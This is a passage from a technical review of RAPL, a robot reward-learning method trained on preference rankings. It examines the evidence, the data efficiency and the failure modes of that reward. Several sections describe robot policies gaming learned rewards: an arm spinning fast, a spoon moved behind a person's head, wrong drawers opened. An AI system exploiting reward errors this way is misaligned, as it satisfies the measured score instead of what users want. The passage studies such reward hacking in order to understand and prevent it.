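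The maps are weaker evidence than they look. Positive and negative numbers cancel in the average, so a position that adds 5 to one embedding dimension and subtracts 5 from another looks dark, even though it may change the cosine distance a lot. The maps also show where a network responds but not what it responds to, so an encoder could respond strongly at the two objects without encoding the gap between them. The papers show only two frames for each network.

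The transport plans from the simulated arm are more relevant evidence, because they come from the calculation that produces the reward. With RAPL's encoder, the plan matched an expert's video frame by frame with another preferred video, but was nearly uniform for a disliked one. The plans shown cover only a handful of videos, so the correlations over 100 videos are the broader test.

### How many rankings RAPL needed

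On the Franka grouping task, Tian and colleagues retrained the encoder with fewer rankings.

| Rankings | Policy success |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 70% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 25 | about 45% |

With the untuned ImageNet encoder, the success rate was about 10% or less. Most of the improvement came from the first 25 rankings, which added at least 35 percentage points. The last 50 added about 5 points, which could easily be noise between training runs.

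The researchers also doubled the direct reward model's data to 300 rankings, which improved its policy slightly. They report that RAPL still outperformed it "by 75% with 50% less training data". This can't mean 75 percentage points, since RAPL's success rate was about 70%. It could mean that RAPL's rate was 75% higher, which would put the direct reward model at about 40%, or that the direct reward model's rate was 75% lower, which would put it at about 18%. The second reading fits better with a slight improvement from 10% or less.

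On either reading, RAPL with 25 rankings did better than the direct reward model with 300, which is a stronger result than the one Tian and colleagues emphasise. But they didn't give the direct reward model more than 300 rankings, so it is unclear how many it would need to match RAPL, or whether it would eventually outperform it. Mattson and colleagues' direct reward model did well with 5,000 comparisons, although on a different task.

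Tian and colleagues also removed the grouping preference from the X-Magical task, so that only reaching the goal mattered. This situation suits a cycle-consistency encoder best. With 150 rankings, RAPL reached about the same final success rate as the cycle-consistency reward did with 500 demonstrations, and its training was steadier. So RAPL doesn't seem to do worse than the cycle-consistency reward when the user cares only about progress. However, the test covers one simple task, and RAPL again had its ten expert videos.

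### Using the reward on a different robot

People may rank videos of one robot and then want a reward for another. In X-Magical, Tian and colleagues learned a reward from rankings of videos of a robot shaped like a short stick. They used it to train a gripper in the avoiding task and a medium-length stick in the grouping task. They also used rankings of Franka arm videos to train a Kuka arm on the grouping task. RAPL's policies again did about as well as those trained on the ground-truth reward, while policies trained on the other learned rewards rarely scored above zero.

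In such a transfer, the transport plans match a Franka expert's video with videos of the Kuka arm, which looks different in every frame. RAPL's encoder still produced a diagonal plan for the preferred Kuka video and a nearly uniform one for the disliked video. An encoder that focused heavily on the arm would have trouble doing this. However, the correlation with the ground truth fell from 0.59 on the Franka arm to 0.47 on the Kuka.

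In the X-Magical grouping task, the success rate rose from about 60% with the short stick to about 80% with the medium one. The 2023 paper reports this as a 33% improvement, which is the relative increase ($80/60 \approx 1.33$), and the 2024 paper reports it as 20%, which is the difference in percentage points.

It is easier to keep two objects together with a longer stick, so the medium stick should do better under any sensible reward. Neither number therefore measures a benefit of transfer. Tian and colleagues make this point too, and reasonably conclude that the reward captured the task well enough for the better-suited robot to use its advantage. A stricter test would have been to train a second reward on rankings of medium-stick videos and compare the two rewards on the same robot.

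The direct reward model's failure to transfer may be due more to its training data than to the method. Tian and colleagues trained it on 150 rankings of a single robot, so it had no examples from which to learn to ignore the robot's shape. Mattson and colleagues trained theirs on three shapes, and it was as accurate on the unseen fourth shape as on those three, at about 85%. In the same study, the encoder trained on triplets did worst on the short stick, ordering only 55% of video pairs correctly. Its training data included the short stick, so a change of robot can't fully explain that encoder's poor results.

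### Three tasks on a real arm

For the extended paper, Tian and colleagues moved to a real Franka arm with one camera on its wrist and another mounted externally. The policy now took images as input, and a person ranked the videos. The three tasks were picking up a cup of water by its handle without touching the inside, picking up a bag of chips by its edges without crushing the contents, and picking up a fork by its handle and placing it gently in a bowl.

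For each task, the researchers tuned the starting policy on 200 synthetic rankings derived from 20 human ones. They tested every policy in 15 random arrangements of the scene. In each arrangement, the policy generated 100 possible motions, a program reduced these to four typical ones, and the robot carried out the most likely of the four. The user then graded the behaviour as good or bad. The alignment score is the share of good grades.

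The last three columns of the table show the average scores over the three tasks and RAPL's lead with its standard error, both calculated from the published scores.

| Source of the rankings used for tuning | Cup | Fork | Chips | Average | RAPL's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 100 manual labels | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
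| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Direct reward model, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Direct reward model, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| TCC with transport | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| R3M with transport | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| MVP with transport | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

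With only 15 trials, chance has a large effect. If a policy's true rate of good behaviour is $p$, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{15}}$$

which is about 0.12 for $p = 0.7$. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.17. By the usual rule of two standard errors, a lead of 0.4 on a single task is convincing in this table and a lead of 0.3 is not quite.

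On the cup task, RAPL's lead passes this test against the starting policy, the direct reward model with 20 rankings, TCC and R3M. On the fork task, it passes against all of these except the starting policy. On the chips task, it passes only against R3M. TCC, the cycle-consistency encoder, was trained without human rankings and scored 0.6 on the chips task, the same as the manual labels, so the chips results alone give little reason to collect rankings.

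Pooling the three tasks gives 45 trials per method and a clearer result. RAPL's average is more than three standard errors higher than the averages of the starting policy, the direct reward model with the same 20 rankings, and all three encoders trained without rankings. Its lead over the direct reward model with 60 rankings is 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. RAPL ties with the manual labels on average, but the true difference could be as large as 0.2 in either direction because the error is 0.10.

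These errors account only for chance variation across the 15 test scenes. The scores might also change with a different set of 20 rankings, another training run or another user, but the papers report no repeats that would show by how much. They also don't report whether the person grading the robot knew which policy was running.

Because the robot executes only the likeliest motion, a modest change in the policy can look large. Suppose a policy grasps the cup by the rim in 55% of its generated motions and by the handle in 45%. The robot grasps the rim and fails the test. If tuning reverses the percentages, it passes, although a robot that chose among the generated motions at random would still grasp the rim 45% of the time.

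### What "5x less" human data means

The extended paper's headline result is that RAPL tunes policies with "5x less" real human preference data. The figure comes from comparing RAPL's 20 human rankings with the 100 manual labels used to tune the policy in the second row of the table. Tian and colleagues didn't look for the smallest number of manual labels that would work. If 50 had worked as well as 100, the saving would have been 2.5x. If the manual policy would have kept improving up to 500 labels, the tie at 100 is little evidence of the best each method can do.

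Each of RAPL's rankings orders three videos, while a manual label for tuning the policy compares two action sequences. Ranking 20 triplets means watching 60 videos, and labelling 100 pairs means watching 200, so RAPL reduces viewing about threefold, compared with a fivefold reduction in the number of labels. The triplets supply 60 ordered pairs and the manual labels supply 100.

In the last step, RAPL's policy also trained on twice as much data, with 200 synthetic rankings compared with 100 manually labelled ones for the other policy. A tie could mean that the synthetic labels were as accurate as a person's, or that they were less accurate but more numerous. Asking the user to check a sample of the 200 would have settled this and tested RAPL's reward directly, but Tian and colleagues report only how the tuned policies behaved.

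The comparison with the direct reward model is more controlled because both methods learned from the same 20 rankings and then supplied synthetic rankings for tuning. The direct reward model left the average score at its starting value of 0.27, while RAPL raised it to 0.67, so how a method used those few labels clearly mattered.

### Which part of the method made the difference

Tian and colleagues attribute RAPL's success to its aligned encoder, and the experiments on the simulated arm offer some support for this. When all the rewards were computed with optimal transport, the encoder trained on rankings led to 70% success, compared with about 10% or less for the other encoders. All the policies received the simulator's true state and used the same learning algorithm, so better vision in the policy can't explain the gap.

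This comparison omits an important baseline, the encoder of Haldar and colleagues, which is trained to predict an expert's actions. Those actions are easy to record in a simulator, so Tian and colleagues could have tested whether 150 rankings train a better encoder than a few action-labelled demonstrations do.

The experiments provide much less evidence about optimal transport itself. None paired the preference-trained encoder with a simpler reward, such as the distance to a goal image or a comparison of frames at the same point in each video. The closest comparison is Mattson and colleagues' triplet encoder, but too many things changed at once in that study to isolate the effect of transport on the reward.

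Work outside RAPL provides some evidence that optimal transport can beat simpler rules. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to copy preference labels from a few labelled pairs of clips to thousands of unlabelled ones, and it worked better than three rules based on similarity alone. But the method gives each clip a single embedding, so its transport plan matches whole clips instead of the individual frames that RAPL matches, and the advantage may not carry over.

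In simulation, RAPL also had ten expert videos that the direct reward model did not get. The 150 triplets contain at most 450 different videos, and an expert video should rank above nearly all of them. Pairing each expert video with each ranked one would give the direct reward model up to 4,500 extra comparisons, ten times as many as it gets from the triplets, without any further human judgements. This might reduce its deficit on the simulated arm. For the real arm, Tian and colleagues don't say how many preferred videos the reward used or where they came from.

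Using expert examples doesn't always lead to better results, however. Mattson and colleagues gave their triplet encoder's reward a set of known goal images that their direct reward model didn't use, but the direct reward model still performed much better.

The simulated labels contained no errors, which also favours the method, since a person would often misjudge the near-ties among random triplets. Tian and colleagues didn't test how quickly performance falls when labels contain errors, and they list robustness to noisy feedback as future work. The real-arm study partly addresses this concern, since 20 rankings from a person were enough to improve the policy. But that person was judging visible differences, such as handle or rim, which leave little room for doubt.

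### Replications and later comparisons

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the RAPL experiments by December 2026. Mattson and colleagues come closest, but they tested a variant without optimal transport. Luu and colleagues cite RAPL but did not include it among the eight other preference-learning methods they compared with their own.

One reason may be that researchers have moved on to a different kind of reward model. RAPL needs new rankings for every task and user, while recent models take a written instruction and score videos of many tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods and mentions RAPL only in a short account of earlier approaches. The survey includes only methods that use CLIP (a network trained to match images with text) or a later large pre-trained model, and RAPL's ImageNet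 encoder predates CLIP.

Their criticism of how the field tests rewards also applies to RAPL. They argue that a policy's success reflects the reward, the learning algorithm and the control system together, so success alone can't show that the reward tracks the task. They recommend testing rewards on videos that separate the task from its usual signs, such as videos of a robot making the right motion without moving the object, putting the object in the wrong place, or achieving the goal and then undoing it. RAPL's disliked videos mostly show a robot breaking the user's constraint while making progress, which is only one such case.

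Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, who also co-wrote RAPL, have since adopted a test that relies more on human judgement. In *Position* (2026), they took real robot videos that people had scored from 0 to 100 and measured how often a reward model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the person did. They tested three recent general-purpose models. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models' rankings matched people's on 72 to 77% of pairs. On tool-use tasks, the match fell to between 52 and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The models gave high rewards to attempts that made visible progress but knocked over a bowl or spilled nuts on the way.

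RAPL's rankings are meant to teach an encoder to notice those kinds of fault, but the paper doesn't include RAPL. Adding it would take some work because the test has only a few videos of each task. For every task, someone would first have to record more attempts, rank about 20 triplets and choose preferred videos. The three models that Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested need no new rankings for a new task.

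## How the learned representation can be wrong

In RAPL the encoder sets the ground cost, so an error in the encoder changes which videos count as good matches. Zhu and colleagues list a mis-specified ground cost among the factors that determine whether a transport method works. Tian and colleagues tested only a few of the ways the encoder can be wrong. Most of the evidence on such errors comes from direct reward models, general-purpose visual rewards and the encoders inside robot policies, so applying it to RAPL is partly inference.

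### Irrelevant features that predict the rankings

Causal confusion means learning an irrelevant trait that happens to fit the rankings. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured its effect on direct reward models trained on 52,326 error-free comparisons of simulated robots. The inputs were numbers such as joint angles and distances, not images, and included everything needed to work out the true reward.

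| Task | Unseen pairs ordered correctly | Policy success, learned reward | Policy success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the policies that did the task, so reinforcement learning wasn't at fault. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, and the arm spun far faster than anything in that data. In the training data for the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The model therefore learned that a smaller signed distance was better, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

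Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching.

Images can make the problem worse. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a user who always wants the robot to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube had the same colour in every training video. They then swapped the colours and measured how many pairs an image-based reward model still ordered correctly.

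| Task | One task, original colours | One task, swapped | Four tasks together, swapped | Four tasks with reasons, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 5% means the model had learned colour and almost nothing about size. A model given the simulator's numerical state instead of images still scored 87% on the pulling task after the swap.

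Training on all four tasks together helped because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two, so no single colour fitted all the rankings. Accuracy improved further when the simulated user also gave short reasons, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turned each reason into a direction in the embedding space, and the training loss pushed the model to predict the preference from the part of the embedding along that direction. In the version without images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy on the picking task from 54% to 78%. Increasing the number of rankings from 200 to 2,000 per task brought only marginal gains to models without this constraint on the embedding.

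### Whether tuning only the encoder avoids the problem

RAPL's labels allow the same confusion. Suppose the best and second-best videos show the robot picking up a large red cube, and the worst shows it picking up a small blue one. An encoder that records only colour places the first two together and the third far away, which satisfies the label. If the preferred videos also show a red cube, a robot facing a small red cube and a large blue one gets the highest reward by picking up the red one.

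RAPL can learn the wrong features even though it trains only the encoder's last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that image networks trained on misleading data often learn the relevant features anyway, but give the irrelevant ones too much weight in the last layer. Refitting that layer on data without the misleading correlation largely fixed the problem. RAPL fits its last layer to the ranked videos, so if colour predicts the rankings there, nothing in training favours size. *Freeze then Train* (2022) found that ordinary training learns the relevant features well only if they predict the labels with much less noise than the irrelevant ones do. Colour is often the less noisy signal in an image, since the apparent size of a cube changes with its distance from the camera.

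RAPL's own experiments support the same conclusion. The direct reward model also had only its last layer tuned, yet it responded strongly to the arm and the background, so the restriction to one layer can't be what made RAPL work better.

The form of the reward probably helps more. In the feeding task, a reward that rises as the signed distance falls is −10 when the spoon is ten centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and +10 behind the head. A reward based on the distance to a preferred frame, where the spoon is at the mouth, is −10, 0 and −10 at the same positions. Matching a preferred video therefore stops the robot from gaining reward by pushing a feature to extremes. It doesn't help with the cubes, because the encoder has dropped the feature that matters in that task.

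Tian and colleagues' clutter test included distracting colours, but they don't report a test in which an irrelevant trait predicted the rankings and then changed. Their transfer to the Kuka arm changed the robot's appearance, but the make of arm couldn't have predicted the rankings because every ranked video showed the same Franka arm.

The simplest precaution, as the four-task result suggests, is to deliberately vary irrelevant traits in the videos before anyone ranks them, though this only works for traits that someone thinks to vary.

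### What the frozen network leaves out

RAPL's last layer can't restore a detail that the frozen network has lost. In practice, the network is more likely to record a detail weakly than to lose it altogether, so it matters how much weak recording harms the learned representation.

Freezing a pre-trained visual encoder can make a robot policy much less successful. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares two policies that differ only in whether the pre-trained encoder stays frozen. Success on a set of simulated tasks was 97.0% with the encoder trained and 77.2% with it frozen. A policy whose encoder started from random values did about as well as the frozen one, at 78.1%. In a similar comparison, *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) reports that freezing the encoder lowered success by 40%.

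Averaging features over the image, as RAPL's network does before its last layer, loses detail too. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) tested this by giving a policy the mean of an encoder's 196 or 256 local feature vectors instead of the vectors themselves. Success fell in 23 of 24 combinations of encoder and task. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), whose experiments include inserting a peg into a hole, concludes that later parts of a policy can't recover local spatial detail that the encoder lost.

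A reward may need less detail than a policy, because it only has to distinguish better behaviour from worse, while a policy must position the gripper exactly. RAPL's success on the grouping tasks suggests that the frozen features held enough information about the gap between the objects, but none of its tasks required the precision of fitting a peg into a hole.

Even when the information is present, a linear layer may not be able to use it. It can subtract one object's position from another's, which is enough to compare gaps, but it can't compute a condition such as "touching the skin, moving along it, and not pressing too hard". Tien and colleagues' scratching task depended on a condition of this kind. Their reward model failed to learn it despite having two hidden layers and all the necessary measurements. Performance rose sharply once they added an input indicating whether the robot had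 scratched.

Unfreezing the network could fix this, but 20 or 150 rankings would then adjust about 11 million parameters, leaving many more ways to fit an irrelevant trait. Whether unfreezing helps also depends on the training signal, and RAPL's rankings are less detailed than the recorded actions used to train policies. *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* (2026) continued to train a vision network on robot video without task labels and found no benefit. A measure of how well the features revealed contact went from 0.69 to 0.67, and a high learning rate damaged the encoder. Tian and colleagues didn't test an unfrozen version of RAPL, so it isn't clear whether unfreezing would help or hurt overall.

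### What the camera doesn't show

Some preferences concern things that no encoder can extract from an image. In the same *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* experiments, force predictions from single frames explained almost none of the variation in force, whichever version of the encoder they used. A user who wants a bag of chips kept intact cares partly about grip force. RAPL could still learn where to hold the bag, because the grip's location is visible and affected the user's ranking. It would have more trouble distinguishing a gentle grip from one that is too firm at the same place, unless the bag visibly deformed.

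Leaving out a relevant feature can also make the reward model rely on misleading ones. When Tien and colleagues removed the information about food from the feeding task's inputs, the success rate of policies trained on the learned reward fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward, also without food inputs, succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. The reward model had also put more weight on a joint angle and on parts of the action that had nothing to do with the user's wishes.

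RAPL's encoder could learn the wrong visual cue if a finger touches the inside of a cup out of the camera's view. A user standing beside the robot would rank that attempt low because of the contact, but the encoder could fit the ranking only through something visible, such as the angle of the wrist. A user who ranks from the video alone wouldn't see the contact, so the rankings wouldn't reflect the user's preference against it. A second camera can reveal hidden contact, but measuring force requires a separate sensor, and adding one would mean giving up RAPL's ability to learn from ordinary video.

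### Which videos people rank

Outside a simulator, nobody can choose videos for ranking so that their true rewards are evenly spread, so the mix of good and bad videos depends on how often the robot behaves well. The table gives the expected numbers among 150 random triplets, assuming each video is either good or bad.

| Share of good videos | Triplets with at least one good video | Triplets with two good videos and one bad |
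|---|---|---|
| 50% | 131 | 56 |
| 20% | 73 | 14 |
| 5% | 21 | 1 |
| 1% | 4 | fewer than 1 |

The last column matters because triplets with two good videos and one bad directly train the encoder to place good videos together and apart from bad ones. A robot moving at random would rarely produce such triplets. On the real arm, the starting policy that Tian and colleagues filmed behaved well in 20 to 40% of the test scenes. If a similar share of the ranked videos were good, about two to six of 20 triplets would be of this kind.

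Videos from the policy have an advantage over an even spread because they show the mistakes the robot actually makes, but they stop being representative once training changes the policy. The feeding robot's spoon went behind the head partly because few training examples had shown it there.

Videos with an even spread of rewards can also be uneven in other ways. For example, they could cover every reward level while the arm stayed on the left in all the good ones. Leaving out bad videos can be harmful. Tien and colleagues simulated a user who skipped any pair in which both attempts were poor. The labels contained no mistakes, and the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with a user who answered everything, but the resulting policy was far worse.

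Actively choosing which videos a user ranks could make better use of their time. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested this on six small grid-world tasks with planted correlations. In one, the agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves. Good attempts go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success. A user's ranking of a video of the agent stopping elsewhere would help show whether success means reaching the goal or keeping the water still.

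The method keeps a probability distribution over the reward model's weights and picks the video whose place in the ranking would reduce the uncertainty most. It then inserts that video into a single ranking of all the videos so far, with ties allowed. On a task with lava to avoid, the average true return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for random questions. The method had the highest average on five of the six tasks, though with only five runs each the statistical evidence was modest. Two standard ways of actively choosing pairs often did no better than random questions. Active choice also can't help if no available video distinguishes between the competing explanations.

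RAPL would get many more labels from a single ordered list than from separate triplets. Fully ordering 20 videos can take 62 or more yes-or-no comparisons and gives 1,140 ordered triplets, while ranking 20 separate triplets takes up to 60 comparisons and gives 20 labels. But the list covers 20 videos instead of 60, so its labels overlap heavily and are less likely to rule out an accidental correlation. Active learning, which Tian and colleagues suggest as future work, should be easy to add, because one could train several last layers on the rankings so far and ask about a triplet that they rank differently.

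### Mistakes, ties and users who disagree

A few wrong labels can considerably damage a direct reward model. Tien and colleagues simulated a user who usually chose the better attempt but sometimes picked the worse one, mostly when the two were close. About 3% of the labels were wrong. The reward model's test accuracy stayed high, but the policies trained on it got much worse, and adding more data of the same quality appeared to worsen them further.

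How much a ranking mistake matters in RAPL should depend on which videos the user confuses. Swapping the best two changes the anchor, but if they are nearly equal and the third is much worse, the new label is still correct because each is closer to the other than to the third. Swapping the worst two reverses the label, though when they are nearly equal the encoder only has to exaggerate a small difference in the wrong direction. Carelessly swapping a good video and a terrible one is more serious, and with 20 rankings, one such mistake affects 5% of the labels.

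Forcing a user to break ties adds random labels. When the two lower videos tie, training could instead aim for equal distances to the anchor, or a probability of 0.5. Chen and colleagues' ordered list handles ties by putting equally good videos in the same place, but one wrong answer can put a video far from its proper position and corrupt every label that includes it.

Disagreement between users is harder to deal with. Suppose one user wants the arm to carry a cup low, and another wants it to stay on the left, away from a laptop. Both rank a video of a low path on the left first. The first user then prefers a low path on the right to a high path on the left, and the second user prefers the reverse, so no encoder can satisfy both labels.

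If a share $q$ of users give one answer to such a triplet, and the encoder is free to fit it, maximum likelihood sets the probability of that answer to $q$. The gap between the two distances is then

$$d(a,c) - d(a,b) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If users are evenly split, the gap is zero, and the reward treats both faults as equally bad for every user. If 70% are on one side, the gap is 0.85 in the majority's favour. The objective that Tian and colleagues print, which sums probabilities instead of their logarithms, would widen the gap as far as possible in the majority's favour and ignore the minority's preferences.

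Users with different preferences can sometimes share an encoder. If one user likes the gripper high on a handle and another likes it low, an encoder that records the height works for both, and each user can supply their own preferred videos. A problem arises when training on one user's labels makes the encoder discard a feature that another user's preferences depend on. A separate last layer for each user would avoid this but require a new set of rankings from each person. Tian and colleagues leave feedback from several people to future work.

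### What happens when a policy trains hard on the reward

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well, so it tends to exploit errors in the reward. RAPL's reward cannot exceed zero, which rules out the runaway scores of the spinning arm. But any image whose embedding points in the right direction can reach that limit, even if it is unlike anything in the rankings. The robot also has to match every frame of a preferred video, which makes exploitation harder but not impossible.

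RAPL's success rates in simulation show no sign of severe exploitation, and tuning on the real arm left little room for it.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that image generators consistently exploited a wide range of other learned visual rewards, producing unrealistic, artefact-filled images that still scored highly. According to *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combining several such rewards only partly prevents this. However, unlike a generator, which can set every pixel freely, a robot can only produce images that physics allows.

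*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from robots. It trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet using Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores videos against a written instruction. The table shows how the policy's behaviour changed, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened a wrong drawer instead |
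|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% before training to 24% after training on Robometer, compared with 10% after training on true completion. The success rate also rose, so tracking it alone would have missed the increase in these failures.

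At the start of training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, most of which achieved little. When training trades reward against staying close to the starting policy, any behaviour whose average reward is above the overall average becomes more common at first. Opening the wrong drawer would therefore become more common at first, even though Robometer scored it slightly below opening the right one.

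RAPL's tuning on the real arm makes the same trade-off, so its reward could have the same effect even when it ranks behaviours correctly. In the pushing example, an encoder that counted both features equally gave transport costs of 0 for pushing the objects together, 3 for delivering them one at a time and 10 for never moving. Suppose the starting policy does these 15%, 15% and 70% of the time. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for departing from that policy, the best policy's shares are the starting shares multiplied by $e^{-\text{cost}/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to 100%.

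| $1/\beta$ | Together | One at a time | Never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 18% | 3% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0% |

The disliked behaviour grows from 15% to 25% before it shrinks, because it first replaces even worse attempts. Tian and colleagues report how often the tuned robot behaved well, but not how often it made each kind of mistake.

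Luo and colleagues turn their finding into a check that needs no training. Someone sorts the starting policy's attempts into types, scores them with the reward, and looks for a bad type that scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. RAPL's user already watches up to 60 videos of the starting policy, so sorting them by fault would add little work. However, Luo and colleagues used more attempts, between 120 and 512.

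Their fix, shown in the last row of the drawer table, re-renders each video with all objects in their original places except those named in the instruction. It requires a simulator, and it wouldn't detect faults such as crushing the bag of chips named in the instruction.

Two other remedies did poorly in Tien and colleagues' experiments. The first penalised the policy for leaving the range of the training data, which a fixed network detected. The policy learned to exploit that network as well, and performance got worse. The second updated the reward model fifty times during policy training. For each update, they took ten attempts from the latest policy and labelled every comparison among them and with the older data. The reward model's test error was very low, but the policies still failed.

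If RAPL's encoder were updated in the same way, the rankings would at least include images that the policy now reaches. But the update would also change the ground costs, so the rewards for every stored episode would have to be recomputed from its saved frames, and the user would have to stay available throughout training. Tian and colleagues suggest such online tuning as future work.

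## Order, pace and brief events that the transport distance misses

Some of RAPL's errors would remain even if the encoder kept everything the user cares about. The transport distance compares two unordered collections of frames and gives every frame in a video the same weight. It therefore ignores the order of events, penalises a robot for spending its time differently from the preferred video, and barely changes in response to events that last only a few frames.

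### Reordering a video leaves its distances unchanged

Let a robot's video have embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let $\sigma$ be any reordering of the numbers from 1 to $n$, so that the reordered video has the embedding $x_{\sigma(i)}$ in position $i$. Let $P$ be any valid transport plan from the original video to another video $y_1, \dots, y_m$. Reordering the rows of $P$ in the same way gives $P'_{ij} = P_{\sigma(i)j}$.

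1. The new plan is valid. Each of its rows is a row of $P$, so it still sums to $1/n$. Each column holds the same entries as before in a different order, so it still sums to $1/m$.
2. The new plan has the same transport cost, because the rows of the ground-cost table move together with the rows of the plan:

$$\sum_{i,j} c(x_{\sigma(i)}, y_j)\, P_{\sigma(i)j} = \sum_{i,j} c(x_i, y_j)\, P_{ij}$$

3. The new plan has the same entropy, because it contains the same entries. The argument therefore also covers the smoothed problem that RAPL solves.
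4. Undoing the reordering turns any plan for the reordered video back into a plan for the original, so neither video can have a better plan than the other.

The reordered video is therefore exactly as far from every other video as the original is. The proof needs only equal frame weights and an encoder that computes each embedding from a single image. Tian and colleagues define RAPL's encoder this way and keep the definition in their 2024 paper.

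Suppose a user ranks three videos, and the two lower ones contain the same frames in different orders. Their distances to the anchor are equal, so the training formula gives the user's answer a probability of one half. Changing the encoder changes both distances by the same amount, so the loss stays at $\log 2$ and the encoder learns nothing from such rankings, however many are collected.

A ranking can even do harm if the worst video is a reordering of the best. Under exact transport, the distance between those two is zero. The label says that the second-best video $b$ is closer to the best video $a$, which is impossible, and the probability becomes

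$$\frac{e^{-d(a,b)}}{e^{-d(a,b)} + 1} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

Training can raise this only by shrinking $d(a,b)$, so a complaint about order would lead it to erase real differences between the best and second-best videos.

The reward also ignores the order of frames. In *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a demonstration that stays in one state and then moves to another. A robot that moves to the second state and then goes back visits each state as often as the demonstration does. Under exact transport, each of its frames earns the maximum reward of zero, even though the robot has undone the task.

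The sharp diagonal transport plans that Tian and colleagues found for preferred videos don't show that the transport distance captures order. If a preferred video ran backwards, its plan would have equally sharp peaks along the opposite diagonal, and the transport distance would be the same.

### When a single frame reveals what happened earlier

Many preferences about order affect which frames appear in a video. In the grouping task, a robot that delivers the objects one at a time produces frames with one object in the goal and the other far away. The preferred video has no such frames, so the transport distance can penalise them.

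Suppose a user wants a robot to disinfect its gripper before it handles food. If the robot moves the food from a tray to a plate and cleans the gripper too late, the video shows the gripper being cleaned with the food already on the plate, a frame the preferred video doesn't contain. But if the robot only squeezes an avocado to test its ripeness and leaves it in place, both orders can produce the same frames. The transport distance between the two videos is then zero, even though the order matters a great deal to the user.

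Physics also rules out many reorderings. A robot can't unbreak an egg. An episode that starts with the drawer closed can't be the opening played in reverse, though it can show the robot opening the drawer and then closing it.

### Pace

The transport distance ignores the order of frames but depends on the share of frames spent at each stage. Suppose the encoder represents progress as a single number, and the preferred video's five frames are at 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 because the person who made it hesitated before starting.

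| Robot's frames | Behaviour | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | Copies the video, including the wait | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | Waits, then stops halfway | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Never moves | 0.6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 | Starts at once and finishes | 0.8 |

The robot that does the job promptly has the highest cost because three fifths of the preferred video's weight is at 0, and the column constraint requires the robot's frames to supply that weight. Ending the robot's video as soon as the job is done would leave frames at 0, 1 and 2 and lower the cost to 0.4, which is still more than the cost of stopping halfway.

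A uniform change of speed also leaves the distance unchanged. If a robot takes twice as long over every stage, each stage's share of the video stays the same and the distance is still zero. A user who wants a fork lowered slowly into a bowl therefore can't express that by slowing the whole video, though slowing down only near the bowl would change the shares.

Choosing preferred videos that contain no hesitations avoids the worst of this problem. Providing several videos at different speeds also helps, because RAPL compares each attempt with the closest video, but someone has to record them.

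### Brief events

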